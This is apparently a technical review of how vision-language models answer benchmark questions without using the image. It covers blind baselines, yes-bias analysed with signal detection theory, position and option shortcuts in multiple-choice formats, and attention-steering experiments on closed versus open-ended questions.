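The low blind scores also reflect how Kołos and colleagues built the set. While writing it, they gave models the questions without the images, then rewrote or removed the questions that models could still answer. They also tested the multiple-choice questions by showing models the image and the options but not the question. When models succeeded more than about 60% of the time, the annotators changed the wrong options, added more or made the question open-ended. Some of the open-ended questions may therefore have started as multiple-choice questions that were too easy.

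Even after that screening, removing the question lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than removing the image did. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% with both, 47.7% without the question and 24.0% without the image. Across the six models, accuracy without the question was 40% to 56% on multiple-choice questions, near 50% on yes-no questions and zero on open-ended ones. A model can apparently find the right option by choosing the one that best fits the picture. This shortcut relies heavily on the image, so a model can't necessarily answer an easy multiple-choice question without it.

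### A Japanese school exam

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) tested nine proprietary models on Japan's 2022 national assessment for ninth-graders and averaged their results. The assessment has 20 multiple-choice and 24 open-ended questions. They scored open-ended answers by character-level F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the characters in an answer overlap with those in the official one.

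| Subject | Multiple choice, with images | Without | Open-ended F1, with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 64.6% | 53.5% | 0.474 | 0.354 |
| Maths | 83.3% | 77.8% | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| Japanese | 82.2% | 86.7% | 0.316 | 0.310 |
| All | 72.8% | 66.7% | 0.479 | 0.429 |

Overall, the models kept 92% of their multiple-choice accuracy and 90% of their open-ended score without the image, so removing it seems to affect the two formats about equally. Subject made a bigger difference than format, as images helped in science but hardly at all in Japanese.

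These numbers are weak evidence, though. The six-point difference in multiple choice amounts to 11 answers out of 180. We also can't correct the open-ended scores for guessing, because a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary still shares many characters with the official one. F1 is also a poor measure of correctness. On the science questions with images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5, 0.52 against 0.49, but human graders accepted 45% of its answers and 75% of GPT-5's. The flat F1 in maths therefore doesn't mean that the models solved the problems equally well without the diagrams.

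The blind multiple-choice score is suspiciously high as well. The prompts asked for the label of one option, and by default Takami and colleagues did not add the full text of the options. A model that saw neither the image nor the options could only guess a label, which would give 25% if there were four options, but the models scored 67%. The high score may have little to do with format. The question text may often have included the options anyway, or the models may have remembered the exam, whose questions and answer key are public.

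### When the right answer is always third

The position of the correct option can affect accuracy more than the image does. In an October 2026 experiment, researchers showed vision-language models two views of an object made of 10 to 15 cubes and asked how many cubes it contained. They then asked the same question with five options, always putting the correct number third. With the images, adding the options raised accuracy by an average of 39 points across 12 open-weight models, and by 58 points for the model that gained most. Without the images, Gemma 4 31B chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

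The researchers built this layout as a control to show that a change of format can raise scores without any better use of the image, so it doesn't estimate the usual effect of multiple choice. In their ordinary multiple-choice tasks they shuffled the candidates, and a model that always chose the same position could score at most 37% on two of the tasks and 51% on the third. Still, any benchmark whose right answers fall unevenly across A, B, C and D has a milder version of the same problem, and subtracting 1/k for chance won't remove it.

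Some of the experiment's open-ended counting questions also survived the removal of the image. When asked how many floors of the object were visible, three models without images answered "3" for every object and scored 43%. When asked to count connected blocks of one colour, they answered "0" every time and scored 51%. Those scores are how often 3 and 0 were the right answers, so retention is zero against a constant-answer baseline.

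### Open-ended questions that need the image less

Constant answers don't explain every case. Ye and colleagues also tested two other models on 2,789 free-form questions from ViRL39K, a dataset for training models by rewarding correct answers. Gemma-3 scored 43.0% with the images and 31.2% without them, a retention of 0.73. InternVL3-9B scored 26.9% and 13.0%, a retention of 0.49. Gemma-3's retention is higher than any Ye and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions.

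These questions give a model no options to choose from, so it must be getting answers from the wording or from memory. A maths problem can state in words everything its diagram shows, so that a model doesn't need the diagram. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. The audit doesn't separate these explanations. ViRL39K also can't be used for a comparison with closed questions, because both models scored near or below chance on its multiple-choice questions even with the images.

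Models can also fail almost completely on some open-ended questions when the image is removed. Ye and colleagues' own training questions asked for a coordinate or a label that could be found only in a plot of labelled points. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 133 of 46,080 answers right, and Gemma-3 got none of the coordinate pairs right.

### Rewording the question

Singla and colleagues found very little guessing on questions from 21 public benchmarks, and they also tested whether rewording the questions made a difference. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each of 540 images. Three were based on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and the fourth on the image alone. Without the images, six open-weight models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% on every version, including the originals. Singla and colleagues concluded that no version had many questions that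 models could answer from text alone.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models can generally do without the image. But the versions differ in wording, not in answer format, so the result doesn't compare closed questions with open ones. The models scored far below what random guessing would achieve on yes-no or four-option questions, which suggests that most of the questions were open-ended. Alternatively, the models may have often declined to answer without a picture.

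That may explain much of the disagreement with other audits. On AI2D, one of the 21 sources, models in *MMGist* that were given the options but no diagram did better than models in *DatBench* that were given the diagram but no options. However, the two audits used different models.

The low blind scores also look less impressive as shares of the scores with the image. Without the image, the six models kept 10% to 15% of their accuracy on the original questions and 9% to 30% on the questions written from the image alone, which Singla and colleagues designed to reveal the least in their text. Removing the image lowered Phi-4 Multimodal's accuracy from 49.8% to 5.2% on the original questions and from 10.0% to 3.0% on the image-based ones. It kept a larger share on the image-based questions because switching to them lowered its score with the image much more than its blind score. That 3.0% represents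 only about 16 correct answers, so a few lucky guesses would noticeably change the share.

### How much of the difference comes from format?

In the current tests with usable baselines, retention varies widely within multiple choice and within open-ended questions:

| Format | Lowest corrected retention | Highest corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | −0.26 (HallusionBench, Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 0.13 (PoVisLE, Gemma 4 31B with thinking) |
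| Multiple choice | −0.03 (MMStar, Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 0.66 (MathVerse, Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
| Open-ended | 0 (coordinate pairs, Gemma-3) | 0.73 (ViRL39K, Gemma-3) |

In each of the last two rows, the lowest and highest values come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the spread. Within a format, retention varied by about 0.7 depending on the questions. Between formats, the gap was 0.32 on MathVerse and 0.23 on MathVista, and some of that must also come from the questions, since the multiple-choice and free-form parts asked about different things.

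How questions are selected can shift results further, and not equally for every format. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that benchmark makers have used to keep their tests difficult. *MMMU-Pro*, for instance, removed questions that at least three of four text-only models could solve, which directly lowers blind accuracy. For their own Korean exam questions, Lee and colleagues instead ran four vision-language models one after another, with the images, and discarded every question that any of them answered correctly. Of 68,214 questions, 3,466 remained, about 82% of them multiple-choice with a single answer and 8% open-ended.

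A filter of this kind removes many questions that models could answer from text alone, since those models would usually answer them correctly with the image as well. It also removes closed questions that models answer correctly by guessing. If four models guessed independently among four options on questions that none of them could solve, at least one model would be right on 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, of them. The models would guess almost none of the equally hard open-ended questions correctly. Even if the two formats began with similar questions, the remaining questions could differ, and a blind test would then measure the effect of the filter as well as that of the format.

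For multiple choice, some effect of format probably remains after all this. A list of options excludes most wrong answers, so a weak language prior that would rarely produce the exact answer can still pick it out of four. On the matched questions from 2015, retention was 0.61 without a list and 0.70 with one, an effect of 0.09. Those models never read the options, but a current model can use them as clues, so the effect could well be larger today. Measuring it would require testing a current model on matched questions in each format, with and without the image, and with the options shuffled.

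## How can a model answer a closed question without looking?

A model can get closed questions right without using the image by saying "yes" by default, agreeing with whatever the question mentions, or picking an option for reasons unrelated to the image.

### Saying yes by default

LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, answers "yes" to almost everything when the questions are hard. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, ran it on several tests in which half the correct answers were "yes". On Winoground, where the true and false captions differ only in word order, it said "yes" 95% of the time and scored 53%. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, it said "yes" 50% of the time when the absent objects were chosen at random and 58% when they were typical of the scene.

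Yes bias therefore seems to grow when a model can't tell the answer. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, found the same pattern when they asked 18 newer open-weight models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Seventeen were biased towards "yes", and the bias grew as the pairs got harder.

Models can also be biased towards "no". *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test built from closely matched images and questions, but tended to favour "no" after further training on preferred and rejected answers. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "no" in language models answering text-only questions.

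*HallusionBench* (2023) measures bias toward "yes" by how far the model's share of "yes" answers exceeds the true share, and by the fraction of its wrong answers that are "yes". Neither measure shows how well the model can tell a right "yes" from a wrong one.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer receives some amount of evidence and reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence when the object is present and when it is absent, in units of the spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

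Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and F the share when it is absent. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A negative c means a lean towards "yes".

Suppose two models are asked whether there is a bicycle in each of 200 photographs, half of which contain one:

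| Model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 |

The models are equally good at detecting whether a bicycle is present, but A answers "yes" too readily and B too rarely. With a neutral criterion, either would score 78%. If only 20% of the photographs contained a bicycle, A would score 66% and B 84%, so the mix of questions alone could make B look much better.

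If the wording gives no clue, a model that does not use the image answers "yes" equally often whether or not the bicycle is there, so its d′ is zero whatever its bias. A model with a strong yes bias can still depend heavily on the image. Comparing d′ with and without the image is therefore a better test of reliance than counting "yes" answers.

Current models have biases this large. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 19 models label 198 portraits as "real" or "AI". Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0% and called almost everything AI-generated (c = −1.10), while Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.3% and called almost everything real (c = +1.45). Claude Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at distinguishing the two kinds of portrait (d′ = 3.41 against 3.13) but less accurate (88.6% against 92.8%) because its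 bias was stronger. A two-answer test can therefore produce a large bias even when "yes" isn't one of the answers.

These formulas assume that a shift in bias leaves sensitivity unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this approximately true of text-only language models. It also found that the criterion, c, depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a value measured with one wording may not hold for another. The formulas don't work when H or F is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly first.

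### Attention to the system prompt

A common explanation for yes bias is that the model pays too little attention to the image. Chan and colleagues tested whether the cause is instead too much attention to the tokens before the image, which include a start marker and the system prompt. These tokens contain little information about the question, yet earlier studies found that they often receive more than 70% of a model's attention. In the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues cut this attention to zero and redistributed it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If these tokens had 70%, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would then have 67% and the question 33%.

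The model said "yes" less often on all six of their main tests, and accuracy rose on five. For the four tests with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, d′ and c can be calculated from the published accuracies and "yes" rates, assuming that every answer was one or the other:

| Question set | "Yes" rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | 86% → 67% | 60% → 66% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
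| SugarCrepe | 92% → 86% | 58% → 63% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| Winoground | 95% → 75% | 53% → 58% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| MME | 42% → 29% | 79% → 73% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The change made the model less likely to say "yes" but no better at telling right from wrong. This would also explain why accuracy fell on MME, where the model already leaned towards "no". Chan and colleagues instead suggest that attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the image, which is enough for MME's broad questions but not for captions that differ in one detail. If the change had given the model better access to detail, d′ should have risen on the other three sets. It did rise on the hardest part of POPE, from 1.94 to 2.12, so their explanation may be partly right.

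Their results on NaturalBench's two-option (A or B) questions also suggest that the change mainly affected how readily the model says "yes". The share of pairs with both answers right rose only from 39.5% to 41.5% on these questions, but from 21.6% to 34.6% on the yes-no questions. In another test, they asked the model whether a picture of strawberries on a pizza showed a normal scene. It answered "yes" before the change and "no" after it, but its explanation described the picture as unusual both times, so it had apparently detected the oddity even when it said "yes".

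On HallusionBench, giving all the system tokens' attention to the question raised accuracy from 46% to 58%, while giving it all to the image raised accuracy only to 52%.

These results may not apply to current models. The same change had similar effects on LLaVA-NeXT 7B but inconsistent effects on the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, and it never improved Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy by more than 0.5%.

### Agreeing with the candidate in the question

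When asked "Is the helmet red?", a model might accept that the helmet is red just because the question mentions that colour. This is easy to confuse with yes bias, but a second question can distinguish them. Suppose the helmet is light blue and the model is also asked "Is the helmet a colour other than red?" A model that says "yes" by default will answer "yes" both times. A model that has accepted red from the first question will answer "yes" and then "no", while one that relies on the image will answer "no" and then "yes".

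*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses reworded questions of this kind on text-only moral dilemmas. It points out that a single "yes" combines a verdict, a preference for the word itself and a preference for whichever answer the prompt lists first. In the ten models tested, the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from those two preferences.

Language models don't seem to have a general tendency to answer yes. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral A/B questions in English into yes-no questions, the number of answers on the "no" side rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The yes bias of some vision-language models is therefore hard to attribute to a yes bias in language models.

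A suggested answer can mislead in open-ended questions too. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) put a distracting fact before each of 300 questions and made three images for each question. One question begins with the fact that camels have humps, then asks which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. The right answers for the three images were camel, horse and tiger, but GPT-4o and three other models answered "camel" every time. On the whole test, GPT-4o scored 66% and people scored 98%. The distracting fact only partly explains the "camel" answers, because most people would guess "camel" from the question alone.

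### Ruling out options

If a question asks for the colour of a sidewalk and offers gray, pink, green and purple, a model can guess "gray" without the image. Zhang and colleagues use a sidewalk question to show how the wording and the options can together strongly favour that answer. *VMMU* (2025), which tests models on Vietnamese exam questions, found that they still beat chance when the visual evidence was missing, and attributes this to elimination and subject knowledge rather than memorised answers. It also estimates that about 42% of models' errors came from sticking with an answer reached without the visual evidence, even when that evidence was provided.

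Elimination can also depend on the image. Rayeed and colleagues asked models for the common names of organisms in photographs. On average, the models got 3.9% right when answering freely and 64.5% with four options, which Rayeed and colleagues take to mean that models recognise names they can't recall. But the wrong options came at random from the same biological class, such as other birds, and the models could often identify a narrower group, naming the right family 38% of the time. A model that recognises a duck can choose the only duck on the list without knowing its species. Guessing also contributes, since it alone would score 25%. These questions weren't tested without the photographs, so the jump from 3.9% to 64.5% shows that the options helped, but not that they made the image unnecessary.

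### Preferring a position or a label

When a model can't determine the answer, it may favour the first option or the letter A. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Flash models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the last. These are older models, and the questions were text-only.

Such a preference raises a score only if the right answers are unevenly placed, as in the cube-counting control from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), where the right answer was always third. A language model that writes a test can create milder imbalances by accident. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions, including questions about images, put the right answer in some positions more often than others. In mathematics, most of them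 favoured A, so a model that also chooses A when unsure would gain points on such a test.

Researchers can detect a position bias by moving the right answer through every position and comparing the scores, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with text questions and found that some models avoided option D. It notes that the test doesn't show whether they avoided the letter or the position. Changing the labels without reordering the options would separate the two.

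### Using only the options

The options can give away the answer even without the question or the image. Suppose they are "a blue car", "a red car", "a green car" and "a blue truck". Someone probably wrote the right answer first and then changed one detail at a time to make the others. "Car" appears three times and "blue" twice, so "a blue car" is the best guess.

Zhang and colleagues note that some benchmark questions can be answered from patterns in the options alone, but they give no separate figure for this shortcut. Kołos and colleagues tested models without the question, but that doesn't isolate the shortcut either, because the models still had the image.

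In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank provided indirect evidence from four models that are now old. They tested the models on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with a false one made by changing a short phrase. Average accuracy ranged from 79% to 88% when the models chose between the two captions, and from 50% to 76% when they saw one caption and had to say whether it matched the image. Chance was 50% in both tasks. BakLLaVA chose the right caption from a pair 83% of the time, but scored exactly 50% on single captions because it rejected all of them.

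Parcalabescu and Frank put the gap down to language. A model that sees both captions can compare them and choose the more plausible sentence, without using the image. But choosing is easier than judging even for a model that relies on the image completely. If Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion, signal detection theory predicts

accuracy when choosing between two = Φ(d′/√2)

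accuracy when judging one, with a neutral criterion = Φ(d′/2).

The most accurate of the four models, mPLUG-Owl3, scored 88% when choosing, which implies a d′ of 1.66 and predicts 80% when judging. It scored 76%, leaving a gap of only four points that a language shortcut might explain. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored 85% when choosing, which predicts 77% when judging, but it scored only 56%. Part of that shortfall comes from a bias towards rejection, as it accepted just 17% of the correct captions. But its d′ when judging was also low, at about 0.6 compared with the 1.47 implied by its choices, and a language shortcut may explain some of that difference. These are rough estimates because the accuracies are averages over several kinds of caption.

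### Remedies and their limits

Image pairs with opposite answers are the most direct remedy for yes bias, since a model that always says "yes" gets no pair right. But they also heavily penalise a biased model that does use the image. LLaVA-1.5 got 21.6% of the yes-no pairs on NaturalBench right. With the same sensitivity (d′) and a neutral criterion (c), it would get about 49% right if its errors were independent. Reporting d′ and c alongside pair accuracy would show whether a model's errors come from bias or from poor use of the image.

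Removing a model's bias can also be mistaken for improving its vision. Contrastive decoding tries to reduce hallucination by comparing a model's normal output with its output from a degraded input. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Yin and colleagues found that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE came largely from changing how often models gave each answer.

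One remedy for multiple choice is to add options. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam questions, has up to ten options per question instead of four, so random guessing can score as little as 10%. But if the new options are implausible, a model that could narrow four options to two can still narrow ten to two. Kołos and colleagues sometimes added "none of the above", which makes elimination less reliable because the right answer may not be among the other options.

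Harder wrong options do more to prevent shortcuts. For questions about birds, Rayeed and colleagues took the wrong options from traits that real birds have, leaving out any that were true of the bird in the picture. When they asked about a marked body part, they added one marker of the same colour and another of the same shape, so that neither colour nor shape alone was enough to find the right marker. But a model also needs finer vision to rule out harder options, so a lower score doesn't prove that a shortcut has gone.

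When the options are shuffled, a model gains nothing on average by favoring one position. *CMMU* (2024) rotates them instead, as Kołos and colleagues did, and measures position bias by how much the results vary. With either method, a model can still prefer an option for its content, such as "gray" for a sidewalk.

### What open-ended questions leave in place

An open-ended question has no options to eliminate, no answer position for a model to favour and no default "yes". A model can still answer some such questions without the image by using general knowledge, as in Zhang and colleagues' example about the capital of Wyoming.

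A model can also guess the most common answer without looking at the image. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for an organism's phylum, its broadest grouping within the animals or plants, half the images showed chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. Always answering "Chordata" would therefore score 50%, and three of the 18 models scored lower. This shortcut works less well for more specific questions, because the most common family made up only 6% of the images and the most common species 0.5%.

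Numerical answers have a similar problem. Rayeed and colleagues asked models to measure beetles from photographs that included a scale bar, and counted answers within 20% of the true size as correct. Giving one fixed length and one fixed width for every beetle would score 41%, but 15 of the 18 models scored less. Their answers varied too little from beetle to beetle, which suggests that they were recalling a typical size instead of measuring. In another task, models had to give the coordinates of a box around an animal, and two of them mostly repeated the example box from the prompt.

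Luo and colleagues' sets of three images, much like pairs, limit how much a model can gain by repeating an answer. The right answers in each set all differ, so a model that gives the same answer every time can get at most a third of them right.

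## Does closing a question change where the model looks?

A model can ignore the image by giving a default answer or using clues in the options. A closed question might also change how the model uses the image when it does attend to it. *Tinted Frames* (Fan et al., March 2026) calls misplaced attention the "principal cause" of lost accuracy on closed questions. The shift in attention looks real, but the evidence that it causes most of the errors is much weaker.

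### Losing a right answer when the format changes

Researchers have long tested models by asking about the same fact in two ways. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) used groups of questions such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?", and counted how many groups a model answered without contradicting itself.

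Fan and colleagues ran this check in one direction, from open-ended to closed questions. They took open-ended questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset, and made more by removing the options from SeedBench, a multiple-choice test of visual reasoning. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each one as a yes-no question and also wrote a four-option version of each GQA question. For the SeedBench questions, they restored the original options. If the model got either closed version wrong, its answer counted as inconsistent.

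Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V each lost more than 15% of their correct GQA answers. The highest loss rates were 26% on GQA and 38% on SeedBench, and losses were largest on questions about counting and spatial relations. This is surprising because the prompt used to rewrite the questions specified easy wrong options and, where the right answer was "no", a clearly false alternative. A model that can name a helmet's colour without being given options should be able to reject an obviously wrong colour.

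However, several features of the test raise the rate. One is that an error in either closed version counts. If a model failed 8% of the yes-no versions and 8% of the multiple-choice versions, and its errors were independent, it would fail at least one version of about 15% of the questions (1 − 0.92²).

Faulty rewrites also count against the closed formats. When open-ended questions were rewritten, human checkers judged the answer wrong for 3.5% of the yes-no versions and 5.2% of the four-option versions. If the same rates held in the inconsistency test and the model lost credit every time, bad rewrites alone would produce an inconsistency rate of about 8.5%. That is an upper limit, because a model's answer can match a wrong answer key. It is also a rough estimate, because the checks covered only 100 rewrites in each direction. Some rewrites that pass a quick check are still doubtful. In one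 published example, the options for where a cup is are "on the left", "on the right", "in the center" and "in the foreground", but a cup can be both on the right and in the foreground.

Starting from correct answers also makes lucky guesses look like inconsistency. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 open-ended questions and guesses the other 400, getting 40 of them right, for a total of 640 correct answers. If it guesses afresh each time, each lucky answer has a one-in-eight chance of being followed by correct answers to both the yes-no and four-option versions, so about 35 of the 40 will fail at least one. About 5% of the 640 would then look inconsistent even if format had no effect. Harder tasks involve more guessing, so a task such as counting would show more inconsistency than easier tasks even if closing the question did no harm. Some of the open-ended questions are also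 easy to guess, such as "Is the black umbrella closed or is it open?", which offers two answers.

Correct answers can turn wrong even when the format stays the same. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, gave 22 open-weight models 1,597 short-answer questions about 100 photographs, first one at a time and then up to 16 in one prompt. Depending on the model, putting the questions together turned 5% to 31% of correct answers wrong and 15% to 30% of wrong answers right. The overall change in accuracy ranged from −12.0 to +6.3 points. Counting only the lost answers would have made the change look harmful to every model, including those that improved.

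Counting in both directions can change the picture just as much for question formats. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of models that listen to recordings, compares results on the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Result on matched items | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 21% |
| Right only in multiple choice | 19% |
| Right only in open-ended form | 6% |
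| Wrong in both | 15% |
| Partly right in open-ended form, so left out | 39% |

Of the 27 answers that models got right in open-ended form, 6 (22%) were wrong in multiple choice. That is higher than the 15% on GQA, even though the same models did much better in multiple choice overall. The reverse was much more common, as 19 of the 40 correct multiple-choice answers (48%) were wrong in open-ended form. Still, options can mislead models. On one item, for example, all five gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

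Vision-language models also tend to score higher on closed questions. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), 25 models scored an average of 23 points higher on spatial questions in multiple-choice form than in open-ended form, and people had nearly the same gap, 22.6 points. *MMBU* (2026) found that 21 models generally scored higher on closed questions about biomedical images, but warns that these gaps mix the effects of limited answers, output requirements and scoring. A model may even correct itself when asked a closed question. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that had mentioned a nonexistent clock in a caption answered "No" when asked whether the image contained one.

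The losses that Fan and colleagues found show that models sometimes fail an easier version of a question they have just answered correctly, but not that closing a question lowers accuracy overall. Yes bias or a poor choice among options may explain some of these failures, and neither requires a change in attention.

### Attention leaves the target

To see what happens inside the model, Fan and colleagues built a second dataset of matched questions, with 10,000 from GQA and about 300 from V\*, a test of small details in high-resolution photographs. Both sources mark the target object with a box. GPT-5.1 put each question into all three formats. The dataset includes questions that models get right and questions they get wrong, so the attention results don't share the one-way selection of the inconsistency test.

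Most of the analysis covers Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On GQA, 19% of the model's attention went to the box around the target when the question was open-ended, compared with about 12% when it was yes-no and about 13% when it was multiple-choice. On V\*, attention inside the box was about half as high for closed questions as for open-ended ones. Closed questions also reduced total attention to the image in both datasets. A larger share of that attention went to tokens with little meaning, and the rest was spread more widely across the picture.

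The formats differed little in the early layers. A larger difference appeared in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22, where earlier research suggests the model combines the image with the text, and it persisted in later layers.

A closed prompt differs from an open-ended one both in the question and in the instruction that follows it, such as "Answer with Yes or No". Fan and colleagues therefore changed one while keeping the other fixed, and measured how much attention varied. They used the coefficient of quartile variation:

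(Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the measurements fall. If these were 10% and 15%, the coefficient would be 5/25, or 0.2. Changing the question produced about three times as much variation as changing the instruction, so an open-ended question would probably keep most of its attention pattern even if the instruction demanded a one-word answer. But the coefficient measures only how much attention varies, not whether a given change raised or lowered attention.

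The wording can also change how much of the image a model needs. Fan and colleagues illustrate a change of question by contrasting "How many dogs are there?" with "Is there a dog?" A model has to find every dog to answer the first, but only one to answer the second. The prompts told GPT-5.1 to test the same knowledge in both versions, so most pairs should differ less than these two questions do.

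The extra words in a list of options can't fully explain the drop, because yes-no questions have no such list and had the lowest attention on the target. To test the effect of unrelated text, Guo and colleagues placed arithmetic and word problems before a question about a photograph and compared attention on the target with attention on random boxes of the same size. The ratio of the two rose by 6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In other models, the change ranged from a 9% fall to a 37% rise. The measure differs from the one in *Tinted Frames*, and the added text came before the question instead of after it. Still, these results don't suggest that extra text alone would cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention on the target by a third.

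Any rewording changes the attention map somewhat. *VisionQ* (2026) tested three models on 200 GQA images and found that the maps for a question and its paraphrase overlapped by 76% to 78%. But ordinary paraphrases should move attention towards the target about as often as away from it, so a drop from 19% to 12% averaged over thousands of questions must have a systematic cause.

One such cause could be that the attention measure starts from the tokens the model writes, which differ between formats. Writing "leather" requires the model to choose the name of a material, while writing "Yes" or "A" only requires it to report a decision it may have reached in earlier positions. The rollout calculation is meant to follow indirect routes from the image, but it can't make the two kinds of token equivalent. Measuring attention at the end of the question, as Guo and colleagues did, would at least show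 whether the gap exists before the model starts its answer.

Results from four other model families were broadly similar, except that Gemma3's total attention to the image could be higher for yes-no questions than for open-ended ones, on both GQA and V\*. Gemma3 still attended less to the target on closed questions, as the others did, so the shift of attention away from the target is more general than the drop in total attention to the image.

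### The case that less looking is enough

Fan and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might attend less to the image on closed questions because it needs less visual information to answer them. If closed questions are easier to answer, the drop in attention would be an efficient strategy that saves effort without reducing accuracy.

A rough count of the information required supports this view. Choosing between "yes" and "no" takes at most one bit, choosing among four equally likely options takes two, and choosing among a dozen equally likely colours takes about 3.6 (log₂ 12). When the wrong options are easy to rule out, the model needs even less detail.

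Experiments that delete image tokens suggest that a model needs the image for only part of its computation when it answers many closed questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, removed all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image tokens at different layers. On the yes-no tests MME and POPE, and on ScienceQA, accuracy peaked when they did this at layer 20. On OCRBench and TextVQA, which require a model to read text in images, it peaked at about layer 27.

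This is the same model in which the attention gap opened between layers 12 and 22 and then persisted. If image tokens are unnecessary after layer 20 for many yes-no questions, the gap beyond that layer may not reduce accuracy, though the gap in the middle layers could still matter. The comparison also varies the task along with the format, because reading a shop sign needs finer detail than checking for a bicycle. Testing the same facts in each format would separate the two effects.

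Text in the prompt can also replace information from the image. Osaka and colleagues found that models depended less on direct access to the image while answering when the text already contained the attributes they needed. An option list also provides attributes but doesn't identify the correct one, so the two cases are only partly alike.

More widely spread attention isn't a reliable sign of an error either. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) examined three older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between the spread of attention and answer correctness was −0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Yet masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, so both models relied on those patches. Xing and colleagues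 likewise show counting questions that LLaVA-1.5 got right while focusing on an irrelevant region, and others that it got wrong while focusing on the relevant one.

More attention to the image can accompany worse answers. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared prompts that put the question before the image with prompts that put it after. It examined 150 pairs in which only the question-last prompt gave the right answer, so they can't show how often this happens. In these pairs, the model attended more to the image and less to the question when the question came first. The final probability of the right answer was 0.14 with the question first and 0.85 with it last.

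Paying less attention to the image could still reduce accuracy, but that has to be shown, which is why Fan and colleagues went on to change the attention directly.

### Steering attention back

Fan and colleagues raised attention to the image on closed questions to its open-ended level by calculating a multiplier for each question. They couldn't copy the weights from the open-ended version because the two versions are worded differently. If the image receives 20% of the attention in the yes-no version and 30% in the open-ended version, the multiplier is 1.5. Each image token's weight then grows by half, and the weights on everything else shrink to a combined 70%. Because all the image tokens' weights grow by the same proportion, the model attends more to the image without changing where in the image it looks.

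A second procedure changes where the model attends while keeping total attention to the image constant. If the target's box receives 12% of the attention in the yes-no version and 19% in the open-ended version, the procedure multiplies the weights inside the box by about 1.6 and lowers the weights in the rest of the image to compensate.

| What the steering raised | Question set | Yes-no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
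|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention to the image | V\* | +2.7 points | +1.6 points |
| Total attention to the image | GQA | about +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| Attention inside the target's box | V\* | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Attention inside the target's box | GQA | about +1.3 | about +1.3 |

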